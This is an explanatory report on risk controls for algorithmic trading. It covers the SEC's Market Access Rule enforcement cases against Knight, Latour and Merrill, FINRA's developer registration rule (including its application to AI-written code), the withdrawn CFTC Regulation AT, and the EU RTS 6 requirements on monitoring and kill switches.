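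Comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it, as the SEC suggested, would have worked faster than any dollar limit. If a customer had asked for 200 shares and the router had already bought 200, the check could have blocked the next order, whatever its value.

### What the SEC faulted

Knight paid $12 million in October 2013 to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Exchanges had enforced the rule earlier. WilmerHale mentions a Nasdaq settlement with the broker Jefferies in December 2011.

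The most direct violations concerned the financial controls. Knight had several checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but the SEC found no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out. A price limit stopped the router from trading more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders like these 212, which had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that would block orders. It evidently knew how to build something similar, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profit and loss.

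The SEC also faulted how Knight managed its software and responded to emergencies. Knight had no written procedures for installing code in SMARS, although other groups at the firm had them. It did not require a second technician to check an installation or anyone to retest old code after changing it. Its technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. According to the order, a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the event, as could a procedure for monitoring the e-mails.

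These criticisms benefit from hindsight. The rule does not mention second technicians or unused code, and a firm reading it in 2011 could not have known that "reasonably designed" covered them. WilmerHale observed that some of the findings resembled Regulation SCI, the SEC's proposed but not yet adopted requirements for important trading systems. The objection has some force, but it would not have spared Knight liability, because the rule expressly requires automatic blocks on erroneous orders and on orders beyond a capital limit, and Knight lacked adequate versions of both.

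Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied, but nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was incomplete for about a year, and for much of that time it omitted a market-making desk. That desk had made erroneous trades in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data to generate quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

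The chief executive's certificate was also defective. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar mistake, and all of them wrongly believed that Knight complied. The certification process did not lead anyone to discover that the firm's router had no adequate check on its output, though certification may still make executives take more care.

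The SEC did not fault Knight for sending orders without human approval. The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, order routers, automatic capital limits and incident response. The list did not include approval of orders. The SEC did want more human involvement when staff installed code and when something went wrong, but staff would not have been judging individual trades in either case.

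Human monitoring was part of the problem. The order observes that PMON "relied entirely on human monitoring". WilmerHale lists reliance on human monitoring, without automated alerts, among the violations, which slightly overstates the SEC's position. The SEC found that Knight had nothing automatic to stop the orders if staff failed to act, but it did not object to people watching the screen. On August 1, staff saw the positions at the opening and still needed about 45 minutes to stop the orders. Better screens and a kill switch might have reduced that to five minutes, but at the average pace Knight would still have been left with more than $700 million of unwanted positions.

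The SEC would have found it hard to charge Knight with failure to supervise under the Exchange Act, because that charge requires a violation by the person supervised, and a technician who forgets to copy a file has probably not broken the securities laws. Under the Market Access Rule, the SEC needed only to show that Knight's own controls were inadequate, and Knight is the sole respondent in the order. The SEC also found that Knight broke the short-selling rules, even though nobody intended the sales, because SMARS marked short sales as ordinary ones and Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares.

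The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. For a firm that trades with its own money, the risk of such a loss is a much stronger reason to install controls than the fine. That risk had not led Knight to install adequate controls, perhaps because nobody there had imagined this particular failure.

### Latour and the parent company's code

Knight's controls were inadequate, but they were its own. The case of Latour Trading, a high-frequency firm that traded only for itself, concerned controls that another party could change.

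Latour made heavy use of "intermarket sweep orders". Under US rules, an exchange generally may not execute a trade at a worse price than one displayed on another exchange. A firm can avoid the delay this causes by using a sweep order to tell the exchange that it is simultaneously sending orders to take the better prices elsewhere. For example, if the Chicago Stock Exchange displays an offer of 100 shares at $10.00 and another exchange offers 500 at $10.01, a firm may use a sweep order to buy the 500 at once, but only if it also sends an order for the 100 in Chicago.

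Latour was not a member of the Chicago exchange, so it sent such orders to another exchange operator, BATS, with an instruction to forward them. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Latour Trading LLC* (2015), Latour's orders passed through software maintained by engineers at its parent company, Tower Research. In 2011 one of the engineers changed this software at the request of a different trading team and removed some code that he thought was inefficient. The change reached Latour's system that July and deleted the forwarding instruction from some of its orders. BATS then executed or cancelled those orders itself, and Chicago never received them. Latour still sent its other orders marked as if it had done its duty.

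Latour had foreseen that shared code might cause trouble. It allowed only a few approved engineers to update the versions it used, and they were supposed to tell Latour about any change that might affect it. This safeguard depended on the engineers recognising such changes, and this engineer did not understand the new message format well enough to realise that his change would affect Latour.

The error lasted 15 months and affected about 9.3 million orders. Latour's automatic surveillance missed the error because it checked orders as Latour's program generated them, before the parent's software translated them for the exchange. Latour found the fault only after FINRA asked about some suspicious trades in October 2012, and then fixed it within hours. Errors in Latour's own code brought the total to about 12.6 million non-compliant orders between 2010 and 2014.

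The SEC found that Latour lacked the direct and exclusive control of its risk controls that paragraph (d) requires. It did not matter that the engineers worked for Latour's parent, or that this change had left the financial limits intact, since another change might not have. The firm agreed to pay a $5 million penalty and hand over more than $3 million in profits, exchange rebates and interest, according to the SEC's *Latour Trading Charged With Market Structure Rule Violations* (2015).

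The harm was less obvious than at Knight. In the two years when most of the errors occurred, they affected about 0.16% of Latour's orders, and its gross gain over the whole period was about $2.8 million. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reports that in June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule that Latour's orders broke, which forbids trading at worse prices. The SEC's chairman called the rule "a grave misstep". The proposal does not concern a firm's duty to control its own checks, and a firm can hardly answer for a control that an outsider can disable without telling anyone.

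### Limits too high to work

Merrill Lynch had the kinds of control that Knight lacked. From 2011, four automatic checks could block its orders based on the number of shares, the value of the order, the price or signs of a duplicate. But in 2016 the firm agreed to pay $12.5 million, then the highest SEC penalty under the rule, because many of the limits were so high that they had almost no effect.

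The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, for which Merrill's limit on a single order was 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading. Other limits went as high as 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. The SEC attributed at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 to Merrill's orders.

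Several of these cases began with human error. In May 2013 a trader worried that an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum might not go through, and entered another for 150,000 without cancelling the first. The price fell from more than $90 to one cent in less than a second. According to Fortune, the relevant limit was 10 million shares, far above the size of either order. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a law blog's account of the SEC's order, describes two more errors. In one, someone at the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, a software company, and the price fell by over 99% in less than two seconds. In the other, a trader sent an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco for immediate execution, although the customer wanted it spread over the day.

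A person had handled each of these orders, but a rule requiring approval might not have helped, since the same trader might well have approved the mistake. A sensible automatic limit could have stopped them. In the Tyco case, the customer did want 200,000 shares, and the error was to send them all at once. A useful limit must therefore apply to the amount that reaches the market in a short time as well as to the customer's whole order.

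SEC Actions reports that when Merrill reviewed its controls, it checked that the blocks were in place and working as expected, but never considered whether the thresholds were too high to be effective. A block set at 25 million shares can work as designed and still let through every mistake the firm is likely to make. Merrill settled without admitting or denying the findings, and a spokesman told Fortune that the firm believed its controls complied with current rules.

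Cases over the same problem continued in 2026. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports an $85,000 settlement over controls at TD Securities and at Cowen, a broker that merged into it in 2024. For more than four years, until April 2026, one limit based on a stock's average daily volume was too high to be effective. Another control allowed prices, in some circumstances, beyond the exchange's guidelines for identifying erroneous trades.

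The firm also used "soft blocks", which hold a suspicious order unless a trader overrides them. This comes close to human approval, at least for the orders that the software flags. The exchange complained that until July 2025 the firm had no reasonable system for recording and reviewing the overrides, so a trader could send a bad order without anyone else ever reviewing the decision. It did not object to the overrides themselves.

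## US rules for the people who write trading algorithms

Under the Market Access Rule, a firm checks an order just before it goes to an exchange, long after the program's developers made the choices that produced the order. FINRA addressed those choices in 2015 and 2016. It first published guidance on how firms should write, test and change their trading programs, then required the people mainly responsible for the programs to pass the traders' examination. The futures market regulator proposed going further but abandoned the proposal.

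### Notice 15-09 and its five areas

FINRA issued Regulatory Notice 15-09, *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*, in March 2015. Its staff had investigated technical problems at firms that used algorithms, and several investigations had ended in settlements, some over weak controls on how firms created, changed and tested programs. Most of the notice's suggestions come from such cases, so they are practical but may miss new kinds of failure.

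FINRA wanted supervision to be "focused on every stage in the process of developing algorithmic strategies", not only on the resulting trades. For example, the broker-dealer whose program buys 200,000 shares for a pension fund might want the program to buy faster when other traders are more active, so that its purchases always make up about 10% of the trading in the stock.

The firm would start with a risk assessment. FINRA suggests that firms look at their trading as a whole and consider forming a committee that includes people from outside the trading desk. A risk officer might ask what the program will do if bad news makes volume jump. FINRA also says a committee should not replace oversight by registered staff. That seems wise, since a committee can approve a program without any one member feeling responsible for it.

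The firm would record each code change, review the test results and get an approval suited to the size of the change. It would validate the new code more than once before installing it, which might have caught the server that Knight's technician missed. It would also keep old versions of the code and a plain description of the program's purpose, so that supervisors and regulators do not have to start by reading the code. FINRA suggests launching new strategies at small scale, watching new code in real time and having a way to disable it in very few steps.

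Someone other than the programmer should test the change on a system separate from the live one and, where practicable, under fast or adverse market conditions. A good tester would notice that the program's own purchases add to the volume it measures. This does little harm when only one copy is running. If other traders exchange 90,000 shares an hour among themselves, the program's buying settles at 10,000 shares an hour, which is 10% of the total of 100,000.

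For live programs, FINRA suggests alerts that quickly reveal unintended results, caps on outgoing messages, and periodic reviews of risk-control settings. Firms should also consider limiting who can access the code and how far a trader can override the controls.

The remaining area is communication between compliance staff and developers. Compliance staff need to understand what the programs do, and FINRA suggests monitoring tools that cover several algorithms acting together. Testing one copy of the program would not show how several copies affect each other. If five customers want the same stock, five copies will each try to make up 10% of the trading, and they will settle at 18,000 shares an hour each, or half of all trading in the stock. Ten copies would together be trying to make up all of the trading, so each would speed up until it reached a limit.

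Little of the notice is binding. FINRA introduces most of its suggestions with the words "firms should consider". It does say firms must have procedures to review and test the algorithms they use, but it derives this requirement from existing duties, including the one in Rule 3110. The other binding rules it cites mostly concern the trading itself. For instance, a quote must represent a genuine bid or offer, and a firm must have procedures to prevent a pattern of "self-trades", in which orders from the same algorithm or related ones trade with each other.

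A firm therefore does not break a rule merely by skipping the small-scale launch. But if its program then floods the market, FINRA could argue that a reasonably designed system would have included one. FINRA also warns that following the whole list would not necessarily satisfy a firm's obligations. Exchanges have firmer requirements. Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in November 2014, requires them to have policies for their important systems and to test those systems, but it does not cover brokers' trading algorithms.

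### Who must register as a trader

FINRA's next step was a binding rule, which the SEC approved in April 2016 and which took effect on January 30, 2017. The rule is now part of FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*. It covers anyone associated with a broker-dealer who is "primarily responsible" for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic trading strategy in shares, preferred stock or convertible debt, or who is responsible for supervising or directing that work from day to day. These people must register as securities traders and pass the Series 57 examination. Those who have registered since October 2018 must also pass a general examination on the securities industry.

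A program counts as an algorithmic trading strategy if it generates orders or does anything with them beyond passing them on whole, such as splitting them. Software that only suggests trades does not count, so a programmer who writes a stock-picking tool need not register if the tool cannot turn its picks into orders.

FINRA explained the rule in Regulatory Notice 16-21, titled *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons*. It wanted every firm to have one or more registered people who understood both the trading idea and its technical implementation well enough to judge whether the program would comply with the law. It did not want to register everyone who touched the code. Applied to a team that makes the pension fund's program follow volume, the rule works out like this:

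| Person | Part in the work | Must register? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist (the head trader) | Decides how the program should respond to volume | Yes, as the person primarily responsible for the design |
| Lead developer | Turns the design into code and directs the other coders daily | Yes |
| Junior coder | Writes part of the code under the lead developer | Presumably not |
| Technology manager | Is the lead developer's boss but does not direct the project daily | No |
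| Technician | Connects the finished program to the firm's systems | No |
| Outside vendor's programmer | Builds a custom version for the firm | No, because the programmer is not associated with the firm |
| Employee who directs the vendor | Tells the vendor what to build | Yes |
| Employee who monitors the program | Reviews how it performs once it is trading | Yes, even if the firm bought it ready-made |

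If one person designs the strategy, writes the code and handles later changes, only that person must register for the design and coding. Registered developers also need a registered supervisor under Rule 3110. Many developers report to technology managers who have never registered, so FINRA lets a firm assign those developers to someone on the trading side instead.

The rule covers changes to an existing program if they are "significant", which FINRA takes to mean code changes that affect the strategy's logic and functioning. Switching to a new supplier of market data generally does not qualify, but changing a strategy's benchmark index does. It is less clear whether adjusting a setting qualifies. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, treats an instruction to adjust a strategy's parameters as a significant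 modification. Based on FINRA's wording, one could argue that raising the volume target from 10% to 15% is not significant if the target is stored as a setting, because no code changes. But the program's trading would increase by more than half, so a cautious firm would leave the change to a registered person.

Because of the technician's exemption, the rule would probably not have covered the person who left Knight's new code off one server. An examination in securities law is also very unlikely to have prevented that mistake. For installation errors, firms still have only the guidance in Notice 15-09 and the general duties it is based on.

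### The industry's objections

FINRA had consulted on the idea in 2015 and received six comment letters. It answered them in its rule filing, which appears in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2016).

Susquehanna, a large trading firm, doubted that registration would prevent unlawful trading. It thought robust system controls would work better, perhaps with training for technology staff and chaperones for those who were not registered. FINRA agreed that controls were critical but replied that a program can run exactly as intended and still break the law. For example, if the programmer doesn't know that short sales must be marked as such, the program will send unmarked orders even when it works as designed.

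FINRA's reply is partly right. A pre-trade control can check whether an order is too large, but it cannot easily detect whether the program is designed to cancel the order before anyone can trade with it, so much depends on the design. It is less clear that an examination improves the design. FINRA said that better education might reduce the violations it had seen, but it did not show that programmers who had passed the examination wrote programs that caused fewer violations.

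Susquehanna also warned that registration would drive away good developers and leave worse ones to build the algorithms. FINRA accepted that the rule might discourage some people, and gave this as a reason for limiting the rule to those primarily responsible. Nobody measured the effect. FINRA had asked how many people the rule would cover and what compliance would cost, but none of the letters gave an estimate.

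The FIA Principal Traders Group, an industry body, supported registering the people who write trading algorithms, but wanted the rule to cover partly automated systems too because they could cause the same problems. FINRA declined, at least at first, and focused on programs that trade without material human intervention. The group's concern was reasonable, because a trader who clicks to release each order may not notice a flaw in the program that proposed it.

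FINRA made one change at the request of IEX, a trading venue, which wanted the rule to cover only "day-to-day" supervisors. FINRA rejected a suggestion from Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, that such rules should be pilots or have expiry dates because technology changes quickly. It replied that it regularly reviews the content of its examinations. These reviews keep the exam questions current but do not update the rule's definitions, which date from before AI systems could write a trading program.

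### When an AI system writes the code

The rule applies to people, so an AI system cannot register. It is hard to decide who is "primarily responsible" for code that no person wrote, and FINRA has not addressed this directly. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, does not mention the registration of developers, though it states that FINRA's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and continue to apply when firms use AI. FINRA is aware that firms may use AI for programming, since its list of uses, quoted in Mondaq's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI and Cyber Risk Management and Governance*, includes generating "functional code".

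In the easiest case, a lead developer uses an AI system as an assistant, reads its output and decides what to install. The developer remains primarily responsible and must register.

The head trader, who cannot program, might describe the volume-following strategy to an AI system and install the result. The closest case in Notice 16-21 is that of a firm using an outside vendor, where the employee who directs the vendor must register. By analogy, the trader must register too, and probably already has. This would satisfy the wording of the rule but not its purpose, because nobody at the firm would understand the code well enough to evaluate it. The examination would not solve this problem, since FINRA uses it to ensure knowledge of securities rules.

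It is harder to decide who should register when an AI agent has standing permission to improve the program. Suppose the agent replaces the strategy's benchmark index, which is FINRA's example of a significant modification, without any person choosing the change. The best candidate for registration is whoever supervises the agent's work from day to day. If nobody supervises it, the firm has significantly modified its strategy with no registered person responsible, and would have difficulty showing that its supervision was reasonable. The firm might argue that the AI company is a third party that designed the change alone, as with a ready-made program. But the agent was working on the firm's strategy with the firm's permission, and even a ready-made program needs a registered person to monitor it.

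FINRA defines a significant modification as a change to the code. Retraining a program on new data can alter how it trades without changing its code in the ordinary sense. Read literally, the definition would cover a new benchmark but might not cover a retrained model that trades quite differently. FINRA would probably resist that reading, given the rule's purpose, but it has not published an answer.

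FINRA's recent guidance deals with AI more generally. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the 2026 report was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to require human oversight of agents and how to track and restrict what they do. For AI tools in general, it suggests that firms test them, log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check the outputs. The logs and version records would complement the archive of code versions recommended in Notice 15-09. The notice also recommends that testing be independent of development. Having the same AI model write both the code and the tests would follow this advice poorly, because a misunderstanding in one could recur in the other.

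In FINRA's report for 2027, a quarter of its member firms reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora. FINRA suggests that agents have no access to trading systems, but like most of Notice 15-09, this is not a rule. The restriction would stop an agent from installing its own changes, but the agent could still write code for an employee to install, and the employee would then approve the software but not the orders it sends.

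### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

FINRA's registration rule does not cover futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures in the US. It proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015 and published a revised version in November 2016.

The proposals, which the CFTC (2021) later summarised in its regulatory agenda, would have required some firms that traded their own money by algorithm to register. They would also have set requirements on pre-trade controls, testing and certification for trading firms, futures brokers and exchanges. Firms would have had to preserve their source code, the human-readable text of their programs. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* explains that firms would have kept the code in repositories that CFTC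 staff could inspect without a subpoena.

The CFTC received 54 comment letters on its 2015 proposal (CFTC, 2020). Critics opposed detailed controls that ignored differences between firms, and saw no reason to register firms that didn't hold customers' money or handle their orders. They also objected strongly to the provisions on source code. JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* plainly sides with the industry. It counts registration and access to code as the most serious flaws, and reports that the 2016 version did little to calm the critics.

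A trading firm's code contains its strategy, and a rival who obtained it could copy the strategy or trade against it. A firm can contest a subpoena, but the CFTC's proposal would have required it to produce its code without one. However, the code may be the best evidence of why a program disrupted a market, and investigators can't examine it if the firm has overwritten it. The CFTC could have addressed that concern by requiring firms to preserve their code while still needing a subpoena to see it. FINRA takes a milder approach than either of these, suggesting in its guidance that firms archive their code and write a plain description for regulators to read first.

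The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal on June 25, 2020, by three votes to two, with Chairman Heath Tarbert and Commissioners Brian Quintenz and Dawn Stump in favor and Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz against (CFTC, 2020). In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC rejected the new registration requirement, access to code without a subpoena, and the prescriptive controls. It can still subpoena a firm's code.

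On the same day, the CFTC proposed a much lighter replacement. It adopted the final version that December by four votes to one, with Behnam dissenting, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) requires futures exchanges to have rules for their participants that are designed to prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions, to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and to promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. An exchange can comply with controls that are "reasonably designed" for the purpose, and the CFTC does not prescribe a particular set. The pre-trade controls apply whether a person typed the order or a program generated it.

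Berkovitz, who had opposed the withdrawal, voted for the principles. In his *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020), he called them "an incremental step" and noted that they apply directly to exchanges but only indirectly to traders. This limits the principles, because an exchange sees only the orders that reach it. It can block an order that is too large, but it doesn't see how the firm tested the program or who approved the latest change. It can require participants to test their programs, but the principles let it decide the details.

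Securities and futures rules can treat the same programmer differently. Suppose a developer at a broker-dealer has primary responsibility for a program that buys an S&P 500 index fund and sells S&P 500 futures when their prices diverge. The developer must pass FINRA's examination because the program trades the fund's shares. If the program traded only the futures, neither FINRA's registration rule nor the CFTC's principles would require the developer to take an examination.

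## European rules on monitoring and stopping algorithms

EU law is more specific than US rules, which largely leave firms to decide who watches a trading program once it is running. In the EU, a trader and an independent risk function must both monitor the program in real time. The firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately. These duties come from Article 17 of MiFID II and from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which lawyers call RTS 6.

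### When trading counts as algorithmic

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". The PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, still uses this wording in its rulebook.

Adding human approval rarely takes a firm outside the definition of algorithmic trading. Under Article 18 of a supplementary EU regulation, human intervention is limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions, according to preset parameters, at any one stage of producing or executing an order. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* contains the UK version. A program that splits a pension fund's order and picks the time and price of each 300-share lot would therefore count, even if a clerk clicked to release every lot.

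ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) also counts orders that a trader must authorise as algorithmic trading. This seems right, since firms would otherwise have a reason to hire people just to click. But the definition now covers almost everyone who trades professionally, and ESMA itself describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception.

Using a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, provided no algorithm executes the trade. FINRA similarly does not require registration for people who write software that only suggests trades. The boundary is less clear if the screen displays "buy 300 shares at €40.02" and the trader copies the order by hand. The program has probably set the order's parameters, so the trading is probably algorithmic. The recitals to RTS 6 exempt programs from the testing rules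 if people execute their orders by hand, and such programs would hardly need that exemption if they fell outside the definition.

MiFID II also defines a narrower category, high-frequency trading. According to JWG, a firm that analyses financial regulation, the definition requires fast connections, heavy message traffic and a system that decides on orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". The directive therefore explicitly regulates trades that no person approves, but does not ban them.

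### The conditions in Article 17

The main provision, whose current text is in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, requires firms to have effective systems and risk controls. These must make their trading systems resilient, give them enough capacity, keep them within limits and prevent them from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. Firms must also test and monitor their systems, prepare for failures and notify regulators that they trade by algorithm.

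The European duty to "prevent the sending of erroneous orders" is worded more strictly than the American duty to have "reasonably designed" controls, but the difference is probably small in practice. The European controls need only be "suitable to the business", and RTS 6 often refers to the nature, scale and complexity of a firm's activities, so European supervisors have much the same room for judgment as American ones.

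RTS 6 contains pre-trade controls similar to those in the US Market Access Rule, and it requires much of what FINRA only suggests about testing. For example, a person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and substantial update. The firm must also record who made any material change to the software and who approved it.

### Who watches the program

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor its algorithmic trading, including its clients' trading under its trading code, whenever it is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must the risk management function or another independent risk control function. The independent monitor may work for an outside company, but must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions.

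It makes sense to have both the trader and a risk officer monitor an algorithm. The trader knows best what the program is meant to do but may be slow to admit that it has gone wrong, while a risk officer knows less about the strategy and has less reason to defend it. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders. It also does not consider an IT department able to challenge a trader, because IT staff lack the necessary powers and tools. Knight Capital's decision to leave its malfunctioning router mainly to technology staff would have been inadequate by that standard.

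The firm's systems must generate alerts within five seconds of "the relevant event". The people who receive them must respond "in a timely manner", but the European Commission did not specify a number of seconds. RTS 6 does not limit how many algorithms one trader may be in charge of. ESMA accepts that the resources firms devote to monitoring will vary with the type and volume of trading. A firm could therefore comply with the five-second rule and still have too few people to act on the alerts.

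### The kill switch

Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The European Commission calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, a desk or a client. Without that information, it might have to cancel every order to stop one faulty algorithm.

Article 12 of RTS 6 refers only to cancelling existing orders, although a kill switch usually also prevents new ones. Article 14 separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system where appropriate. A firm needs to be able to do both, because an algorithm still running could replace its cancelled orders almost at once.

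RTS 6 lets each firm decide who holds the kill switch, but compliance staff must either have direct access to it or be able at all times to contact someone who does. The firm must write a policy on using the switch, train staff in its emergency arrangements, and review and test those arrangements every year. Regulators and exchanges must always be able to reach the people who monitor trading, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours. Article 12 does not require a second person to approve cancelling the orders, so a firm can let whoever sees the problem first act alone.

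Stopping a program can also do harm. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, and a program stopped while buying one security and selling another may leave the firm with only half of the intended position. The firm must therefore be able to shut the program down without disrupting the market and have another way to manage its remaining orders and positions.

Market makers have a further reason to hesitate before stopping an algorithm. Article 17, in the directive's chapter *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, requires a firm with a market-making strategy to have a written agreement with the trading venue and controls that ensure it meets its obligations at all times. The directive exempts exceptional circumstances, but a trader may not know within seconds whether an alarm qualifies.

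### One alarm, second by second

Suppose a firm in Amsterdam trades its own money with a program that buys a share whenever the share looks cheap. At 10:00:00 the program's price feed freezes at €50.50 while the real price falls to €50, so the program treats every offer at €50 as a bargain. It buys 100 shares 200 times a second, or €1 million of stock a second, and enough sellers are in the market to keep the price steady. No single order breaks a limit on price, value or size. The firm's monitoring system is set to raise an alert when the position passes €3 million.

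| Time | What happens | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The feed freezes and the program starts buying. | €0 |
| 10:00:03 | The position passes the alert level. | €3 million |
| 10:00:08 | The alert appears on the trader's and the risk officer's screens, at the last moment the rule allows. | €8 million |
| 10:00:12 | The trader has read the alert and opens a second source of prices. | €12 million |
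| 10:00:20 | The trader sees that the two prices differ. The risk officer calls to ask whether the buying is intended. | €20 million |
| 10:00:25 | The trader uses the kill switch, which cancels open orders and shuts down the program. | €25 million |
| 10:01:00 | The risk officer compares the firm's records with the exchange's to confirm the position and check that no orders remain. | €25 million |
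| 10:05:00 | The trader and the risk officer agree how to sell the shares. A compliance officer calls the exchange. | €25 million |

The firm has bought 500,000 shares through 5,000 orders. If it sells them for 20 cents less than it paid, it loses €100,000. The assumed reaction times are fairly optimistic, since both people are at their desks and take the alert seriously. Even so, the program buys €17 million of the €25 million after the alert appears. If the trader had been away and the risk officer had needed two minutes to find someone with access to the switch, the position would have reached €128 million.

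The result also depends on the position size at which the firm sets its alert. Article 16 does not define "the relevant event". In this example, the five seconds start when the position passes €3 million, not when the feed freezes, so a firm that set its alert at €20 million could meet the deadline and still learn of the fault 25 seconds after it began.

### What a person can do in time

A program that reacts to a new price in ten microseconds can react 500,000 times in the five seconds that the rule allows for an alert. Nobody can judge orders at that pace. By the time a person sees the alert, the bad orders have gone out, and the person can only limit how many follow.

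Monitoring helps more when a fault would otherwise last longer. Merrill Lynch's mistaken Anadarko order did its damage in less than a second, too fast for monitoring to help. Knight's faulty router ran for 45 minutes. If someone had stopped it after 25 seconds, Knight would, at the router's average pace, have had about $62 million of unwanted positions, less than 1% of the eventual total.

RTS 6 also requires "repeated automated execution throttles", which count how many times a strategy has run and automatically disable the system after a preset number, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A throttle set at 500 repetitions would have stopped the Amsterdam program after 2.5 seconds, when it held €2.5 million of stock and had not yet reached the alert level. The example is therefore possible only if the firm set its throttle above 5,000 repetitions or justified not having one.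 ESMA allows firms to omit a type of control that is not relevant to their trading if they explain why in their yearly self-assessment.

A throttle stops the algorithm automatically and leaves a person to decide whether to restart it. People are much better placed to make that decision than the decision to stop, because the trader can take ten minutes to find a frozen data feed and the firm only misses trades in the meantime. If the firm has only a kill switch, the algorithm keeps adding to its position while the trader decides whether to stop it.

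People are also useful when an alert has an innocent explanation. A position limit reacts the same way to a frozen data feed and to a rush of genuine trading after a takeover bid. A trader can read the news, ask the exchange what is happening and stop one program while leaving the others running. But if most alerts are harmless, the trader may start dismissing them. RTS 6 requires firms to review each year how well their systems for detecting market manipulation minimise false alarms. Article 16 contains no such requirement for real-time alerts, where a slow response can do more harm.

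RTS 6 requires people to approve an individual order in one case, when a pre-trade control has blocked the order and the firm still wants to send it. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may override the control only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Such orders should be rare, and because they have already been stopped, people have time to consider them.

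ESMA also distinguishes between hard blocks, which traders may not override on their own, and soft blocks, which warn them at a lower threshold. Hard blocks are compulsory, while ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. It suggests that overriding a soft block should require an active step, such as entering the order's details again. Retyping a price takes longer than clicking "OK", and the trader may notice the mistake in the process.

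### Staff and the yearly self-assessment

Article 3 of RTS 6 requires a firm to employ enough staff who understand its trading systems and strategies, how to monitor and test them, and the firm's legal obligations. Risk and compliance staff must also be able to follow up alerts and have enough authority to challenge traders. All compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work.

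RTS 6 requires each firm to specify the skills its staff need, train them and regularly evaluate them. It does not require an examination like the one FINRA sets for the people mainly responsible for trading algorithms. The firm's own training can be more relevant, because knowing how a particular program behaves is more useful during an alarm than knowing securities law in general. But the firm is also assessing itself, and a regulator may not discover that the standard is low until it inspects.

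Each year the firm must assess its algorithms, its governance, its plans for emergencies and its compliance with Article 17. The risk management function writes the validation report. If the firm has an internal audit department, that department then examines the report, and senior management must approve it. The firm must correct any deficiencies identified in the report. ESMA expects the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article and indicate whether it complies with each relevant one.

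The assessment includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages that the firm handled in the previous six months. The firm must test whether its controls, including the kill switch and real-time alerts, can withstand these conditions. A stress test might reveal a weakness like the one in Knight's main monitoring tool, which fell behind when trading was busy. However, a faulty program could generate far more than double the usual traffic.

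### What supervisors found

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. In August 2025 the UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which covered ten firms that trade their own money. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and examined some areas more closely, partly through meetings with the firms.

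The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, and that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Most had complete inventories of their algorithms and introduced new ones cautiously, often starting with small pilot trades. At some firms, even minor changes to an algorithm needed a senior manager's approval.

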